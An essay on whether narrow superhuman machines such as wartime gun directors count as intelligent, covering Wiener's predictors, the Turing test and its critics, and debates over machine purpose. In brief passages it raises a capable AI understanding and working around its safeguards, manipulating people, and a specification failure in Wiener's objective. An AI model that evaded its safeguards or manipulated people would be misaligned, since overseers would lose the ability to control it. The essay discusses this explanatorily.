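# Whether Narrow Superhuman Machines Such as Targeting Systems Count as Intelligent

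## Targeting machines and the three questions in dispute

A tracking and targeting system is a machine that estimates where an object is and how it is moving, predicts where it will be, and points something at it, usually a gun or a missile. By 1943 the best of these machines calculated faster than any gun crew could. None could hold a conversation or do anything else outside the job. People still disagree about whether such a machine is intelligent. They also disagree about whether the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, is the right way to decide, and about whether making such machines safe teaches anything about AI far more capable than people.

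### The aiming problem

In the Second World War a heavy anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds or more to reach its target, and an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second covers three kilometres in that time. *Electrical Gun Director Demonstrated* (Bell Laboratories Record, 1943) reports that Harvey Fletcher, who directed physical research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told an audience that pointing the gun straight at the aircraft would miss by two or three miles. The gunner had to predict where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived and aim there.

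The simplest way to predict where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives is to multiply the aircraft's velocity by the shell's flight time and add the result to its present position. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who worked on the problem for the American government, pointed out in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) that this is strictly accurate only for perfectly straight flight observed with a perfect instrument. Real aircraft wander in bumpy air, and the people tracking them make errors. A small error in position can cause an error in the velocity, which is then multiplied by the flight time.

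For example, suppose an aircraft is flying straight away from the gun and a radar measures its distance once a second. The machine estimates that the aircraft is 1,000 m away and moving at 150 m/s, so it predicts a distance of 1,150 m one second later. The radar then measures 1,170 m, 20 m more than predicted. The machine adds half of that error to the predicted distance, giving 1,160 m, and a fifth of it to the speed, giving 154 m/s. If the shell will take 8 seconds to arrive, the aircraft should travel another 8 × 154 = 1,232 m, so the gun should aim at 1,160 + 1,232 = 2,392 m. The machine repeats this process with each new radar reading.

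The correction is only half of the 20 m because the gap could mean either that the aircraft had sped up or that the radar reading was wrong, and one reading isn't enough to tell which. The designer picks the two fractions as a compromise. Larger fractions make the estimate catch up sooner when the aircraft changes speed, but they also let through more of the radar's noise. Engineers call this scheme an alpha-beta filter, after the two fractions. Over eight seconds, the speed correction of 4 m/s moves the aim point by 32 m. This matters because Wiener counted a shell burst as a hit only if it came within 40 yards, or about 37 m.

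The machine estimates the aircraft's position and speed, which it cannot observe exactly, predicts the aircraft's future position from them, and uses the error of each prediction to improve the next. This use of error is feedback. George Philbrick, an engineer on the wartime fire-control committee, wrote in 1945 that the alignment error "serves as datum for its own annihilation", which became the title of Mindell (1996), *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering. The feedback here comes from outside the machine, from the aircraft's movement across the sky (Open University, *Machines, minds and computers*).

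The procedure contains no language, and its only goal is the one its designer built in. It does not represent what an aircraft is or whose it is, so if it is given the positions of a flock of geese, it will aim at the geese. The same arithmetic would work for a ship or a lorry, but it is useful only for targets that move fairly steadily.

Bell Laboratories' M9 gun director, which American forces had in the field by 1943, solved the problem in three dimensions. Two soldiers kept telescope cross hairs on the aircraft, one following its compass direction and the other its height above the horizon, while a separate instrument supplied the range. The computer converted these readings into distances north, east and up, worked out how fast each was changing, and averaged out the wobble that the pilot and the two soldiers introduced. It then allowed for gravity, wind, air density and the sideways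 drift of a spinning shell, among other things. *Artillery Predictor* (Lovell, Parkinson and colleagues, 1946), a Bell Laboratories patent for a computer of this kind, lists only a fuse setting and two angles as output.

*Valuable Device* (1943), a summary of a New York report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, quotes a laboratory spokesman who called the M9 "super-human" because the human mind cannot do the calculations fast enough. The guns the M9 aimed brought down aircraft with far fewer shells than gunners had needed in the First World War. But "super-human" fits the arithmetic better than the whole job, since two soldiers still had to find the aircraft and follow it. Later batteries used a radar that tracked the target automatically.

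### Wiener's predictor

Wiener wanted to predict an aircraft's path more accurately than a straight-line forecast could. He volunteered for war research in September 1940, as Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, and set out with the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a predictor that would learn the habits of a particular flight. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explained why this seemed possible. A pilot cannot fly however he likes. Too sharp a turn will make him black out or break up the aircraft, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fly as he was trained. His path should therefore have statistical regularities. A machine could measure how strongly the motion at one moment correlates with the motion some seconds earlier, and use those correlations to weight its forecast.

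In a laboratory trial, an operator chased a spot of light along a wall using a control designed to give him a misleading feel for his own hand movements. This produced a wandering track similar to an aircraft's. A circuit tuned on earlier runs predicted the track to what Wiener called a very significant degree.

Wiener's statistical method showed no clear advantage on real flights. He calculated his weights from recorded flight 303 and used them to forecast 20 seconds ahead from 10 seconds of past motion. He compared this with a simple rule, which was to draw a line from the aircraft's position ten seconds ago to its current position and extend it by twice its length. On flight 303, the statistical method scored 43 hits and the simple rule 41. On flight 304, which he had not used to set the weights, the statistical method scored 48 and the simple rule 53. Wiener wrote that a prediction method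 must work on courses other than the one used to design it, and by that standard his had failed. He attributed this mostly to the length of the forecast, since 20 seconds gives a pilot plenty of time to change what he is doing.

The same figures are relevant to safety. Wiener designed his method to minimise the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, rather than to maximise hits, because hits are awkward to handle mathematically. He knew this was a flawed substitute, since all misses beyond a certain distance are equally useless, but squaring gives the largest ones the most weight. On flight 304 his method seemed to have the slightly smaller squared error, but the simple rule had more hits. AI safety researchers call it a specification failure when a machine does what its stated objective rewards and not what its makers wanted. Wiener's case is a mild one, and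 he foresaw it, but it occurred in a device that could neither use language nor plan.

He advised the government to concentrate on faster production and simpler equipment. Haigh (2003), in a review of Mindell's later book, *Between Human and Machine*, notes that the wartime committee dropped Wiener's design as far too complicated and turned to simpler ones that worked equally well. Haigh adds that engineers had been developing feedback devices long before Wiener wrote about them, so he did not invent the idea.

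Wiener added the claim that the idea applied to people. Feedback that is too strong makes a machine overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same when reaching for something like a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately identified the condition as purpose tremor, which doctors often find after injury to the cerebellum. In 1943 the three published a paper that defined purposeful behaviour, without mentioning mental states, as behaviour an observer may interpret as directed at a goal.

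The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition excluded nothing. He asked whether a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve had that as its purpose. Wiener and a colleague replied, as Najafi and Galison describe, that they were content to call even a weighted roulette wheel purposeful, but that it was passive, whereas a guided missile or a predictor was active. The stronger claim survives in IEEE SMC's *This month in History* (2026), a piece from an engineering society, which equates a person reaching for a cup of coffee with a heat-seeking missile on the ground that both run the same basic algorithm. That may be a fair description of the reaching, but it leaves out whatever made the person want coffee.

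### What the terms mean

A narrow machine is built or trained for a single task or a small fixed set of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The distinction concerns breadth, not skill. A ten-year-old child has general intelligence but would be very bad at the job that the M9, a narrow machine, did very well.

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a specific task, by a specific measure, and implies nothing about other tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. "Superintelligence" is a much broader term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A machine could be superhuman at aiming, chess and long division without being close to superintelligent.

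In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The more often judges mistake the machine for the person, the better it does. Restricting everyone to text prevents appearance and voice from revealing the machine. It also excludes a gun director, which cannot produce sentences.

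### Three questions

The first question is whether a narrow superhuman machine is intelligent. Some people say yes, because they take "intelligent" to mean good at a difficult task. Others say that intelligence requires breadth or understanding, and that a gun director has neither. Still others think intelligence comes in degrees and place the gun director near the bottom of the scale. People who lean towards yes often accuse the other side of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

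Whether the Turing test is the right way to decide if a machine is intelligent is a question about method. The answer depends largely on whether passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, necessary for it, both, or merely some evidence of it. If passing is sufficient, every machine that passes is intelligent, and if it is necessary, no machine that fails is intelligent.

Whether passing a Turing test is sufficient for intelligence is no longer an abstract question. *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality*, in The Week, reports that researchers at the University of California San Diego have suggested that two language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3, passed the test. National Geographic gives a reason to doubt Turing tests, which is that experts broadly agree such systems are not sentient. That objection is weaker than it looks, because sentience is the capacity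 to feel, and a machine might conceivably be intelligent without it.

The remaining question is whether the dangers found in one kind of system, and the remedies that work there, carry over to another. Someone who thinks they do could argue that narrow machines and superintelligence share the features that cause trouble, such as badly chosen objectives. A skeptic could reply that a superintelligence could understand its safeguards and work around them, which no gun director can do. The dangers might also carry over without the remedies, and Wiener was already using simple machines to warn about more capable ones in 1960. Some systems may also fall between narrow machines and superintelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI system could be catastrophically dangerous without surpassing people in every ability, provided it could manipulate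 them or pay them to act for it.

People can learn about safety from a targeting system even if it is not really intelligent, though these questions are easy to confuse. Wiener describes a ship's steering engine in which feedback that is too strong swings the rudder too far one way, then further the other, until the mechanism breaks down. Hardly anyone would call a steering engine intelligent, but engineers learned from such devices that a hard correction applied late can make an error worse, and this lesson holds for any system that uses its own errors to correct itself.

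The reverse inference also fails. The M9's crew could stop it at any moment by not loading the guns, and that safeguard worked because the machine could not notice the crew or get around them. Even if the M9 were intelligent, the safeguard's record would therefore be very weak evidence of whether it would stop a system that could do both.

The Turing test is just as weakly related to safety. The judge assesses how closely a machine's conversation resembles a person's, so a machine could pass and still be as dangerous as a person can be.

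The first two questions are linked only if passing the test is necessary for intelligence. In that case the gun director is not intelligent, because it cannot pass. If passing is only sufficient, a machine that cannot pass might still be intelligent. Someone who rejects the test altogether needs another way to decide whether a machine is intelligent.

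## What Turing's text says about a machine that cannot converse

Several passages in Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced his test, bear on gun directors, though he did not discuss them there. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?", decided that arguing over the ordinary meaning of the words would not answer it, and replaced it with a game. A judge in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked how often the judge would be wrong if a machine took the man's part. Some scholars think the machine has to pretend to be a woman, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Turing Test* favors the usual view that it has to pretend to be a human being of either sex.

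### What the judge may ask

Turing used typed messages to separate physical from intellectual abilities fairly sharply, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may boast about their strength or heroism, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations".

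Turing's test does not let the judge ask a gun director to bring down an aircraft, but he could still ask for the calculation. One of Turing's specimen questions gives the positions of three chess pieces and asks for a move. Similarly, a judge could type in an aircraft's position and speed and the shell's flight time, and ask where to aim. The M9 gun director would fail because it could not read the question or answer questions on other subjects, such as Turing's request for a sonnet.

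Even an M9 that could type would gain nothing from its speed in Turing's game, because it would have to hide the one thing it did better than any gun crew. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may have made the error on purpose, because he later writes that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its "deadly accuracy" did not expose it.

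Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. In the same way, a machine might fail the imitation game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection to the game "a very strong one". He answered only that if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game well, we need not be troubled by it. The objection therefore still applies to machines that fail.

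### Why failing proves nothing

Turing's answer makes sense only if passing his test is a sufficient condition for thinking and not a necessary one. Anyone who wins an Olympic sprint is a fast runner, but a woman who has never won one may still be fast, especially if she has never entered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that intelligent creatures might fail Turing's test because they do not share our way of life or refuse to play games of pretence.

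Anyone who treats a pass as evidence of intelligence, rather than proof, must also treat a failure as evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 machines are intelligent, that 50 of those 100 pass, and that 9 of the other 900 pass by luck or trickery. A machine that passes then has a 50 in 59 chance of being intelligent, about 85%. A machine that fails has a 50 in 941 chance, about 5%, down from 10% before the test.

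Failing the test is not even weak evidence that a gun director such as the M9 lacks intelligence. The M9 could not produce sentences, so it would fail whether or not it was intelligent. The claim that a machine without language cannot be intelligent needs a separate argument, because the test result does not support it.

Turing asked whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in the game, not whether all digital computers or those then available would, so he was not trying to sort existing machines. He limited the game to digital computers, which would have ruled out the M9 because it calculated with continuously varying voltages. He thought this restriction mattered little, because a digital computer could imitate such a machine closely enough to fool the judge.

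Late in the paper, Turing wrote that intelligent behaviour "presumably consists in a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", though only a slight one. The M9 did nothing but disciplined computation, so on this view it was probably not intelligent. But Turing was writing about machines that learn, he hedged the remark, and it does not follow from anything in the imitation game.

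### Criterion or definition

The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Turing offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* sets out Copeland's main evidence, a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said he did not want to give a definition and saw no need for one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science agrees that Turing took doing well in the imitation game to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

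The 1950 paper supports Copeland even without the broadcast. In it, Turing called the objection that machines might think differently from people very strong. If "thinking" simply meant passing the test, a machine that thinks but fails would be a contradiction in terms, and he could have dismissed the objection in one sentence.

Other writers read the paper as giving an operational definition, which defines a word by a procedure for checking whether it applies. Proudfoot (2022) notes in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that Turing's biographer, Andrew Hodges, describes it this way, and argues against him. The cognitive scientist Robert French also reads it this way in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), where he puts the definition as "Whatever acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent."

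Whitby argues in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* that commentators caused the operational reading when they began to speak of a "test", whereas Turing had always been careful to speak of a "game". This isn't quite right, because Turing's paper uses the phrase "our test" three times. But a test need not define what it tests for, just as a pregnancy test doesn't define pregnancy.

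The dispute matters less for gun directors than it seems to. Under French's formula, anything that acts intelligently enough is intelligent, but a machine that doesn't may still be intelligent. The test could rule out the M9 only if passing it were necessary for intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies one recent paper that makes this claim, by Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti in 2020, and remarks that they must have a quite different test in mind.

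### Passing without intelligence

The best-known objections to the test concern the other half of the claim, that whatever passes is intelligent. Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, made one of them in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If a conversation has a time limit, the judge can type only a finite number of things. Block imagined that programmers had written a sensible reply to every possible remark at every stage of the conversation and stored them all in an enormous table. The machine looks up what the judge has typed so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass, but Block thought it had "all of the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether a machine is intelligent depends on what goes on inside it as well as on what it does.

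One reply is to accept that the table machine has some intelligence, since it processes information, however clumsily. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. A more common answer is that nobody could build the machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Proudfoot accordingly reads Turing's criterion as applying only to machines in the actual world. This reply works against the table, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it does not show that every other way of faking a conversation is impossible.

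In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a man locked in a room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass in Chinese writing, and he follows an English rule book that tells him which symbols to pass back. If the rules are good enough, the people outside will think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, even though the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so a machine could pass Turing's test without understanding a word.

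The usual answer is the systems reply, one of six replies listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. It holds that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing, just as a single brain cell's ignorance doesn't show that the person understands nothing. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still know no Chinese. His critics can say that the man's head would then contain two systems. At this point both sides rely mostly on intuitions about a case nobody has encountered.

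If Searle is right, his argument applies to every program, including one that converses perfectly. A fluent machine and a targeting program would then both lack understanding, and the targeting program's inability to speak would make no difference. Block's table machine has a huge range of behaviour with almost no processing behind it, while the M9 calculated its answers from live measurements but could do only one thing. Anyone who agrees with Block therefore has to examine how the M9 worked and decide whether that sort of processing counts as intelligent, and Turing's game provides no criterion for deciding.

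In 1976, before Searle and Block published their objections, James Moor argued that passing Turing's test is evidence of intelligence but not proof of it, which answers both objections well. We judge that other people think from how they behave, and Moor saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. Kaas (2023) explains in *Transcendence* that if we opened up a machine that had passed and found Block's table, we would be right to change our minds, but we don't have to open up every machine before drawing any conclusion, since we don't do that with people. Turing had made a similar point about oral examinations, which teachers already used to find out whether a student understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion".

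Moor's view gives up certainty, but it explains why the test impresses people who know its logical faults. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2008) likewise notes that philosophers mostly agree passing is not strictly sufficient for intelligence, yet denying intelligence to a machine that had passed a full, live test would seem merely stubborn.

Moor also claimed that the test lets a judge examine, directly or indirectly, almost any activity that would count as evidence of thinking. Kaas disagrees, and thinks the test measures only one kind of intelligence. His example is AlphaZero, which cannot pass the test but in his view undeniably plays chess, Go and shogi intelligently. Aiming also supports Kaas's view. A judge can find out by typing whether a player knows how to lead a moving target, but not whether the player can hit one, since many people could explain the technique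 well and still miss.

### Human likeness as the standard

French accepted that anything able to pass Turing's test would be intelligent, but he objected that only something very like a human being could pass. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers cannot agree on what flying is, so they track a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell the two apart. Helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds all fail, though the philosophers assure inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing."

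Helicopters fail the Seagull Test although they fly, and so do bullets and soap bubbles, which the philosophers don't want to count as flying. A gun director's failure in Turing's game is uninformative for the same reason. People who think it is intelligent in its own way compare it to the helicopter, and people who think it is a mere mechanism compare it to the bullet, but it would fail in either case, so the failure doesn't show who is right.

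French supported the parable with questions he called subcognitive because their answers depend on associations people form without noticing. A judge might ask how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a film star, or of a child's teddy bear. Most people find it awful for the star but sweet for the bear, where it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge would ask a sample of people such questions the day before, then see which player's answers were closer to theirs. French thought the associations came from a lifetime in a human body. The questions would expose even a person who was normal except for having eyes on his knees, he argued, because that person would have experienced bicycles and long trousers differently. Ten years later, French (2000) still held in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as people do.

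Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tested part of this claim with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. He assumed that a word's associations show up in the words near it. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a glamorous actress, he took the pages containing "actress" and "glamorous" and calculated the proportion that had "actress" within ten words of a word beginning "Flu". He did the same for an accountant in a film and for a teddy bear, then rescaled the three proportions to run from 1 to 10.

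| Role for "Flugly" | Pages with a match | Pages searched | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 1 |
| Accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 2 |
| Teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 10 |

The order matches French's own. The actress's rating rests on a single page, and Turney himself turned the questions into searches, so the evidence is thin, but it shows that text written by people contains some of the associations that French thought a machine could get only by living. The language models that researchers in San Diego later reported as passing the test had not lived a human life either. Turney still agreed with French that the test is too strong, because a truly alien intellect would certainly fail it.

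In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford (1995) argued that judging machines by their likeness to people had damaged their field. They pointed out that a machine playing Turing's game must talk like a person, think constantly about the impression it is making and conceal any inhuman talents, so the game rewards "an artificial con artist". They compared such imitation to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. By their account, aviation advanced quickly once engineers stopped copying birds and worked separately on problems such as lift and stability.

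When critics called specialised programs idiot savants, Hayes and Ford replied that people should "rejoice in making useful idiot savants". They wanted several themselves, for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns, and noted that nobody criticises most machines for performing only their intended task. A gun director is such a machine. However, Hayes and Ford were defending these machines as worthwhile products of AI research, and a machine can be worth building without being intelligent.

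Their case against the test as a research goal is stronger than their case against it as evidence. They say that it can detect only complete success, and that a player has to be convincing almost all the time. Turing's prediction was more modest. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Experimenters can also measure partial success by recording how often judges go wrong or how confident they are. The complaint that the test is biased towards human beings counts against the test only if failing is supposed to show a lack of intelligence.

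### Tests confined to one task

Narrow machines could take Turing's test if it were restricted to what they can do. Turing described a test of this kind in 1948, in which a judge plays chess against a person and against a second player who follows a chess program worked out on paper. He said he had done something like it, and that the judge might find it quite difficult to tell the opponents apart. An equivalent test for gunnery would show the judge only where the shells burst. Proudfoot stresses that the 1950 game, which allows almost any topic, is a much harder test.

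In 2003 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate specialists, proposed a test that lies between the two. The judge, a leading scientist in some field, questions a colleague and a machine about that field and tries to tell them apart. The judge can set problems, ask for explanations and demand theories. The machine would need to answer follow-up questions as an expert would, but it would not need to know anything about sonnets. A gun director would still fail, because it produces an aim point and cannot explain it.

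Hassanat (2014), in *Bypassing CAPTCHA by Machine*, restates Turing's test so that a machine is intelligent if it does at least as well as a person of average intelligence at any specific, well-defined task that requires human intelligence. He cites Turing in support, quoting a passage that describes machines as ugly and each "designed for a very limited purpose". But Turing was reporting other people's opinion in that passage. He thought they had seen only limited machines and wrongly concluded that all machines must be limited, and he attributed many of the limits to small storage capacity.

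Hassanat tried his version on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. He sent 60 four-letter images to a simple character-reading program and to six students, who read ten each. The program read 89.58% of the letters and 65% of the whole images correctly, compared with 83.75% and 53.33% for the students. Hassanat concluded that the judge could not tell machine from human.

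The judge in this experiment asked no questions. He compared the accuracy of the answers and assumed that the more accurate one came from a person, which reverses Turing's point that excessive accuracy exposes a machine. The verdict also changed with the set of images. The same program read 70% of ten images from a Jordanian government website correctly, while one student read all ten. Under Hassanat's rule, the program was intelligent on the first set of images but not on the second. The samples are tiny, but larger ones would not solve the problem, because the rule measures performance on the material the experimenter chooses.

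In Turing's game the judge chooses the questions after the machine's builders have finished their work, so the builders cannot prepare an answer to each one. A good run of answers is therefore a reason to expect good answers to questions the judge did not ask. Restricting the test to one task weakens that inference. It also undermines the best reply to Block, which is that a lookup table for open conversation would not fit in the universe. A table for noughts and crosses fits in a small computer and never loses a game, yet few people would call it intelligent.

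Hassanat's restriction does more harm than Feigenbaum's because it stops the judge from asking anything the builders did not foresee. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the design of the first Loebner competition prevented any useful outcome. The competition was an annual contest based on Turing's game, and at first it confined each conversation to a single topic. Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, puts tests of single abilities at the bottom of a scale and calls them "toy" fragments. The typed test comes above them, followed by a test in which a robot must match everything a person can do in the world. Aiming a gun might be part of that test but would not be enough to pass it.

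The M9 would meet Hassanat's standard for the aiming calculation if the calculation "requires human intelligence". People used intelligence to do it before 1943. Hassanat's rule rests on an assumed answer to the disputed question of whether a machine needs intelligence to do the same calculation. He says that by "intelligent" he means only getting a job done as accurately as an average person would. By that definition, both the M9 and a pocket calculator count as intelligent.

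## Arguments over whether excelling at one task is intelligence

A simple acoustic torpedo has microphones on its left and right sides. When a ship's propellers sound louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, so it keeps heading for the noise even if the ship changes course. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine that is purposeful in itself, not just useful for someone else's purpose. If that is right, some narrow machines already have purposes, which people usually attribute only to living things.

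### The purposeful torpedo

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) considers only an object's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, ignoring how the object works inside. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, as a torpedo does and a thrown stone does not. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, meaning directed at a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event.

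"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not count every machine as purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose but does not move towards any final condition. People can fire a gun at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because its remaining error controls what it does next. Signals from the target restrain movement that would overshoot it, which is negative feedback.

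A snake striking at a frog also has a goal, but the strike is too fast for the snake to correct. A shell cannot correct its course after it leaves the gun either, whereas the torpedo can until it hits.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked behaviour by how much prediction it needs. A cat that runs to where a mouse is going to be makes a first-order prediction, because it foresees one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They thought rats and dogs probably could not manage the third or fourth order, while people might go much higher. A gun director works out the paths of both the aircraft and the shell, so it ranks above the cat. That would be strange if the ranking measured intelligence, but Rosenblueth and colleagues made no claim about intelligence in their 1943 paper.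 They even predicted that learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary" in any robot engineers could then build.

### Taylor's objection

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the original paper, carried a criticism by Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's answer. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argued that the definition of purpose was far too broad. Almost anything would qualify, including his example of a clock that breaks down on New Year's Eve. He found the definition of behaviour just as loose. It covered any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a still object would be behaving if other objects moved around it.

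Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They also offered a new example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a mechanism was steering.

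Taylor answered that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes the behaviour will help bring it about, though the agent need not be conscious of the desire or the belief. On this view, only the driver has a purpose, however similar the driver's chase looks to the mechanism's.

The car example is less persuasive if we imagine watching longer. The driver might brake on recognising the man as his brother, or park and wait for a better opportunity. A mechanism that only tracks would do neither. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, since it is still a difference in behaviour, but then one chase isn't enough to show that the driver and the mechanism have the same kind of purpose.

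Taylor also argued that it is hard to say what an inanimate thing's goal is without implicitly relying on human purposes. In the Second World War, for example, Allied ships towed noisemakers, and German acoustic torpedoes steered for the noisemakers. Judged by its behaviour alone, a torpedo that hit one had reached its goal, the loudest noise. We can say it missed only because we know its designers wanted it to hit a ship.

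Philosophers spent decades trying to tighten the definition of goal-directedness. One popular approach defined a goal-directed system as one that can reach its goal from many starting points and returns to its course when disturbed. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl does both, since it rolls back to the bottom from wherever it is pushed. To exclude such cases, Ernest Nagel added the requirement that independent variables govern the system. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If the definition demands two separate restoring forces, he offers a steel pendulum with a magnet under it. He concludes that the approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value.

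The 1943 paper rules out the marble and the pendulums because they don't supply their own energy. But a steam engine does, and James Watt's governor gives it a speed to return to. When the engine speeds up, the governor's two spinning weights swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and when it slows, they drop and let more in. Anyone who says the torpedo has a goal should probably say the same of the engine.

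Saying that a simple sound-homing torpedo has a goal is harmless as long as nobody infers intelligence from it. A system can have a goal without being good at finding ways to reach it. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings stay pressed against a card placed in their way, but Romeo will climb a wall. The torpedo is closer to the filings. If a sandbank lies between it and the ship, it will steer toward the ship's noise and run aground.

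### Armer's continuum

In 1960, Paul Armer, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed that people stop treating intelligence as something a machine either has or lacks. He described it as a continuum with many dimensions that included both people and machines, though machines were still low on it in most respects. He allowed that there might be a limit to how far machines could go, but saw no evidence that they were close to it.

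On Armer's view, the M9 gun director is very high on one dimension, the speed and accuracy of a certain kind of prediction, and at or near zero on most others. A ten-year-old child is far ahead of it on nearly everything else. Which of them is more intelligent overall depends on how much weight each dimension is given, and numerical measures of intelligence require a choice of weights.

Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the American National Security Agency, ran into the same difficulty when he asked his colleagues what would convince them that a machine was intelligent. He told a conference in 1964, in *Time Is*, that some would be satisfied if it outperformed some human being, while others wanted it to outperform all of them. He thought machines might already have met the lower standard, because some people perform so badly. He also asked who would be the judge if a machine met the higher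 one. Neither standard specifies the task, so the M9 met both on the aiming calculation but neither on conversation.

Campaigne also thought that intelligence was composite, and cited people who do arithmetic with great ease but cannot understand social relations. That supports Armer's view that intelligence has many dimensions. But if arithmetic is one of those dimensions, a pocket calculator also has a place on Armer's continuum, so saying that the M9 is "on the continuum" tells us almost nothing unless we also say where.

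### Ping-pong as a test of mind

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), denied that intelligence was a continuum. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that people could program digital computers for only two of them. He thought significant progress in the other two would need a different sort of machine, more like the brain. If he was right, many successes with narrow machines might still not lead to anything close to human intelligence.

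One of Hubert Dreyfus's examples was a tracking task, ping-pong. According to Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Dreyfus argued in 1967 that nobody could reasonably expect a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer to move fast enough to play it. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, subtitled his memo "A Budget of Fallacies", so his summary may well be unfair. Dreyfus argued more broadly, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that skilled people use their bodies without working through rules.

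Ping-pong poses a problem similar to the gun director's, but allows much less time to solve it. A ball travelling at 7 metres per second crosses the 2.74-metre table in about 0.4 seconds. In that time the machine must measure the ball's motion, predict where it will arrive and get the bat there. Papert replied that deciding whether a particular arm is fast and precise enough to intercept a ball is "a routine, technical problem", and that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty could have nothing to say about it. He was right about the engineering, since Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories built a robot in the 1980s that played against people.

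But Papert's answer does not support calling the ping-pong robot intelligent. If returning the ball is a routine control problem, a robot that returns it demonstrates good control engineering and perhaps nothing more. Dreyfus's example treated the task as a more important test of mind than Papert's answer did. Success would have refuted Dreyfus's prediction about what computers could do, but would not have shown that the robot had a mind.

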